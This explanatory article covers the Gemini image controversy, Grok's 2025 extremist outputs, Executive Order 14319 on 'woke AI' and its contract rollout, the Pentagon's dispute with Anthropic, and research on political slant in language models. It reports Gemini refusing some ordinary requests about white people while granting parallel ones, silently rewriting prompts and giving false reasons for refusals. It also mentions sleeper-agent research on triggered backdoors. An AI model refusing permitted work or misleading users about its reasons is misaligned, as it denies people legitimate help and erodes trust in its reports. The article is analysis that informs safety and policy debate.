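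Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found this proposal reasonable, though he doubted that people could agree on who should appear in an image when the prompt doesn't specify. He was less convinced that Google had merely lacked skill. He argued that expertise can help only if a company wants to serve the user's intent, and that Gemini had overridden clear requests.

Mitchell also guessed that Google had given too little power to the people best at foreseeing how AI would be used. Solana's sources said that Google's Responsible AI team had championed the prompt-rewriting system. If so, Google listened to specialists in bias, though perhaps not to the experts in social science and human-computer interaction whom Mitchell had in mind.

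Thao Phan, who studies race and gender in technology, thought the outrage needed more explanation than the error. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, she argued that fixes such as prompt rewriting are brittle but often all that developers have. Commentators could have blamed the brittle fix, but they saw a "woke conspiracy" instead. Phan called this "paranoid whiteness", a fear of replacement, familiar from anti-immigration politics, that leads people to look for evidence of victimhood even in obviously fake pictures. She wrote that real attacks on minority workers in AI companies received less attention.

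Phan's argument helps explain why a software fault became a national political story. Romero, who is from Spain, also thought the pictures attracted so much attention because of America's culture war. But Phan doesn't deal with the refusals, in which Gemini did treat white people differently. Her account also doesn't fit critics such as Silver and Thompson well, since they objected to specific results they could see or reproduce.

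### Why the episode interested people who worry about AI risk

Mowshowitz argued that the affair mattered for AI safety whether or not Google had wanted these pictures. If it had not, a company known for its caution had released a leading model that failed at its makers' own aims, even on ordinary requests. If it had, the people in charge had chosen badly, and knowing how to align the model did not prevent that. He suspected a mixture of the two. The damage was mostly to Google's reputation, but he warned that a similar mistake could be catastrophic in other circumstances.

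Mowshowitz was also worried about deception. Gemini appeared to change users' requests without telling them, and it gave false reasons for refusals, such as claiming it could not draw specific ethnicities. A month earlier, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some critics replied that developers could simply avoid training models to deceive. Mowshowitz answered that companies were already rewarding models for misleading users when it suited the companies, and that models would learn to mislead in other situations too.

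This argument is hard to apply to Gemini's rewriting. If a separate model changed the prompts, as Solana's sources said, the chatbot did not have to learn to conceal anything. The false reasons Gemini gave are a better example, but they don't prove that Google trained it to lie. Language models have no reliable access to the causes of their own behaviour, so Gemini may have produced a plausible reason because it could not report the real one.

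Other people objected that the fault was easy to fix, and Mowshowitz partly agreed. He suggested asking the language model how often a given kind of person would appear in the requested scene and adjusting the prompt accordingly. He thought that in a day he and one engineer could probably build a version that was right about 99% of the time, but that reaching 99.99% would be incredibly hard without much more computing power. Wan and colleagues later restored the lost accuracy in experiments using facts from Wikipedia, which supports his view that large improvements were possible. But a company must first realise that it needs a fix, and Google had released Gemini without one.

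Another objection was that the affair concerned "AI ethics" and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. This is largely right about the technology, since researchers who fear a catastrophe worry about highly capable systems that pursue their own goals or resist correction. Gemini did neither, and Google could switch off its image generation at will. The episode is better evidence about how companies behave. Mowshowitz's main lesson was that a safety plan shouldn't depend on large companies avoiding stupid mistakes, and the Gemini affair is a good example of such a mistake.

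He also feared that "safety" would become a partisan word. Companies use it for filters on offensive pictures, and other people use it for preventing human extinction. If the public came to see safety measures as "woke", he argued, opponents could cite that as a reason to resist every restriction on AI, including those on deepfakes and on systems that could kill people. At the time, he had seen only one person make this mistake.

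Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, similarly complained that people also used "alignment" to mean "systems that scold users". He had given up on the term "AI safety" but thought "AI alignment" was worth saving. His preferred substitute was "AI notkilleveryoneism".

The two uses of "alignment" concern different problems. A chatbot that refuses to draw a white couple and lectures the user may be doing exactly what a nervous company wants, so the dispute is about whose wishes should count. Leslie argued that people share very few values, and suggested that companies should be open about their politics or let users choose the kind of answer they want. Yudkowsky worried about whether developers can make a very capable system do what anyone wants. People who ask only whom an AI is aligned to can overlook the possibility that it isn't aligned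 to anyone.

### Grok's opposite error in 2025

Musk's company xAI later had a similar problem with the opposite political slant. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim, in replies to X users who had asked about other subjects. xAI said an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's replies on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes by employees and monitor its answers around the clock.

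On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The update had been live for 16 hours and included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reply like a human, and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, these instructions caused Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its other values and to echo extremist posts.

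Grok's July failure is a closer parallel to Gemini than its May failure. Google tried to correct for too many white faces and xAI for too much political correctness, and both disowned the results. The technical errors differed, though. Gemini ignored the historical context of a request, while Grok followed its context too closely and copied the views expressed there. In May, if xAI's account is right, Grok followed an instruction that someone had deliberately inserted against company policy, whereas Google openly defended its aim of showing a range of people.

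xAI also disclosed more than Google did. It quoted the instructions that it blamed for the July posts and published its system prompts, so outsiders could check part of its explanation, though not its claim that the May change was unauthorised. Without the same from Google, outsiders still can't tell how much of what Gemini drew was what the company had asked for.

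## How did "woke AI" become a political slogan and a rule for US government buying?

The phrase "woke AI" is older than Gemini's pictures. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks American conservatives were complaining about its politics. On 16 December Elon Musk wrote on Twitter (now X) that the danger of training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was deadly. By treating political slant as a kind of falsehood, he turned a complaint about values into one about accuracy. The US government framed the issue the same way two and a half years later.

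### From ChatGPT to the vice-president

The early evidence came mostly from pairs of prompts, like the later tests of Gemini with Chinese and white couples. In January 2023 Nate Hochman reported in National Review, under the headline "ChatGPT Goes Woke", that the chatbot would not write a story about why drag queen story hour is bad for children but would write one about why it is good. In February users found that it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. The journalist Aaron Sibarium asked ChatGPT whether it would be acceptable to utter a racial slur if that were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb, and it answered no. A year later a user asked Gemini a variation of this question, about misgendering Caitlyn Jenner. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, tested ChatGPT more systematically with 15 political questionnaires, 14 of which placed it left of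 centre. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias".

Musk also had a product to sell. He founded xAI in 2023, promised a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, and pitched Grok as the alternative to "woke AI" from Google and OpenAI, according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

Gemini's pictures were the strongest example for people who complained of "woke AI", because anyone could see the error at a glance. The New York Post called the chatbot "absurdly woke". Musk wrote that he was glad Google had overplayed its hand, because this exposed its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

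House Republicans focused on whether the Biden administration had pressured AI companies. In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report that accused the administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. On 13 March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Elon Musk's xAI, and asked for their communications with the Biden administration.

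At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance alluded to the Gemini affair, mocking attempts to tell people that "George Washington was Black" and that American soldiers in the First World War were women. He promised that AI systems developed in America would be free of ideological bias. By then the affair had become a political anecdote, and its details mattered little. Washington is one of the poorly supported examples of Gemini's images, and the soldiers in the well-documented ones were German.

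### Executive Order 14319

Trump turned the complaint into policy on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He announced it and two other AI orders that day at an event co-hosted by the All-In Podcast, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. One of the podcast's hosts, the investor David Sacks, was Trump's chief adviser on AI and had criticised Gemini's pictures in 2024. Sacks credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke" for the order.

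The order gives three examples of the problem without naming any company. In the first, a major model drew popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. The model is plainly Gemini, and the X account End Wokeness had posted pictures of the same three groups on 21 February 2024. The order says the model did this because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements", though Google has never confirmed whether training or instructions caused the errors.

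According to the order, "another AI model" refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. This closely matches a Fox News Digital test of Gemini from the same week, although the order's wording suggests a different product. Fox asked for images celebrating the diversity and achievements of white people, and Gemini replied that it was hesitant to comply, though it was willing to help with the same request for other groups. The last example, a model that would not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, matches Gemini's answer about Jenner, though Grok gave a similar one. If these matches are right, all three examples come from one chatbot in one week, 17 months before Trump signed the order. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), leaves out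 the refusal to celebrate white people.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
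- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The exception at the end is broad. The model may write a partisan speech if a federal employee asks for one. A vendor may also keep an ideological judgment in its model if it discloses it, which the order lets vendors do by sharing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Under the neutrality principle, then, Google's main offence would have been concealing its diversity instruction. A published instruction might have met that principle, but it would still have conflicted with the truth-seeking principle once it changed how soldiers of 1943 looked.

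Contracts must also make the vendor pay to take the system out of service ("decommissioning costs") if an agency cancels because the vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order creates no legal rights, so nobody outside government can enforce any of this.

The order defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". An image generator such as Imagen 2 produces pictures, so the order's main rule does not cover the product in its leading example. The mismatch is smaller if Gemini's errors came from prompt rewriting, because a language model would then have written the faulty descriptions, but the order does not make that argument. It leaves agencies to decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, with guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees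 federal spending.

### From the order to contract terms

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, missing the 120-day deadline by 21 days. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to include the principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. It expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

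Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle drops the words "such as DEI". Read literally, it applies equally to dogmas of the right.

Most of the guidance concerns paperwork. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a model or system card like OpenAI's for DALL·E 3, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can ask for more, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and results from tests using pairs of politically opposed prompts. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. For image generators, agencies should, "where practicable", use the guidance to decide what documents to request. A vendor might therefore have to document a system that draws Black Founding Fathers, but OMB set no test of historical accuracy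 for pictures.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* pointed out that the guidance bans no particular model. The firm still called the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms affect how companies design their products.

Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract language. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, had more trouble. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model complied. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, without the qualifier about commercial efforts. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that this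 was the one area where the new version was stricter.

Companies objected that they could not promise this. Many federal contractors sell access to models that somebody else built. Palantir, which supplies data software to the government, called the idea that it could answer for models outside its control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said that contractors selling other developers' models cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality".

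GSA largely gave way in its final clause, which mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped their liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But the government kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

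The Pentagon kept more of the original language. In a memo of 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template clauses to "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. So at the end of 2026 a company selling the same model to two parts of the government could face two different standards. The standard that names the principles applies at the Pentagon, although OMB had exempted many Pentagon systems.

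There is much less to report on enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok (2026) wrote in March, in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, that the administration had not acted on the evidence against Grok. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and other groups had sent OMB examples of Grok's output, including claims about "white genocide" and doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. Agencies kept using Grok under a contract xAI signed in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. Because that contract predated the guidance, agencies had to revise it only where practicable.

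### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known official attack on a "woke" AI company had little to do with slanted answers. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon's "AI will not be woke" and that its systems would operate without ideological constraints on lawful military uses, NPR reported. According to Defense One (2026), the strategy the Pentagon released with the speech barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, echoing the order, and separately required contracts to permit "any lawful use" of the AI.

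Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" in a post (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk.

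The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's model, so nobody had to show that the model gave false or partisan answers, and none of this relied on Executive Order 14319. "Woke" had come to cover a company's safety restrictions as well as its diversity instructions, much as Mowshowitz had feared in 2024.

The courts have split on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She struck down one of two designations and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted that restrictions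 on a model could cause military operations to fail and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

### Should the government have such a rule?

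The case for the order is that the government, as a customer, needs accurate products. Agencies use language models to summarise reports and help deliver benefits, and officials rely on those summaries. On this view, a hidden instruction that changes facts for political reasons is a defect, whichever side it favours. The order also does not apply to private sales, and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. Even Hickok, who has criticised how the administration carried out the order, called its principles great ones to aim for.

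Critics reply that nobody can say what the terms require. Developers disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion or immigration would look like. The principles can also conflict, since a truthful answer about who won the 2020 election will seem partisan to some users. OMB dealt with this by asking for documents instead of defining neutrality. That makes the rule easier to follow, but Hickok objected that vendors then largely assess themselves and receive the complaints about biased answers.

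The order's account of DEI is also one-sided. It counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, although these are subjects of academic research as well as political causes. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the implications for Black communities deeply concerning. The order's description of DEI appears in its statement of purpose, not its principles, so it does not forbid models from discussing these subjects, but a cautious vendor might still avoid them.

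That kind of caution was the main worry in the Associated Press's July 2025 report, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants to censor their chatbots*. Jim Secreto, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, said that using contracts as leverage put strong pressure on companies to censor themselves. The report compared the order with China's approach, where regulators vet chatbots and developers must filter out banned subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, answered that the order doesn't require or forbid any particular output and mainly asks for disclosure.

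Chilson is right about the text of the order. China's rules apply to chatbots offered to the public, while the order applies to federal purchases and lists no forbidden topics. Secreto's point about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells one model to everybody has a reason to adjust it for its most powerful customer. Earlier that month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had shown what officials might object to when he threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with legal action because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated this as consumer deception, although such a ranking is an opinion that a user asked for.

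The administration's treatment of Grok and Anthropic weakens the case for the order more than the order's wording does. Grok stayed in use even though it had produced some of the most notorious political output of any major chatbot, while Trump tried to expel Anthropic from government for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its answers. Vague standards make such selective treatment easier. Supporters could fairly reply that the government should enforce the order evenly, with published tests, rather than abandon it.

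### Do language models lean left?

Researchers have tested part of the factual claim behind the slogan. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but Republicans saw a larger one. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, those of Musk's xAI second, and Google's the least. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

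This is good evidence that ordinary users notice a lean, but it measures people's perceptions. An accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party on a question. The 30 questions also cover only a small part of politics.

The companies' own tests find much less bias. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than its predecessors on some 500 prompts, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any. In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether models helped equally well with requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, using 1,350 pairs of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Both companies used their own models as graders, so their tests may have missed biases that the graders share.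 Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the scores may not apply to them.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a popular political questionnaire differently when they had to pick an option than when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording also changed their answers. This weakens early results such as Rozado's, which relied on such questionnaires.

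A political slant in a language model does not prove that anyone intended it. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, only to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models still preferred left-leaning political statements, and the larger ones did so more strongly. The cause could be hidden political patterns in the training data or something the models had learned earlier, but the researchers did not intend this preference. The order forbids developers only from "intentionally" encoding ideology, so a slant that arises in this way would not violate that part of the order.
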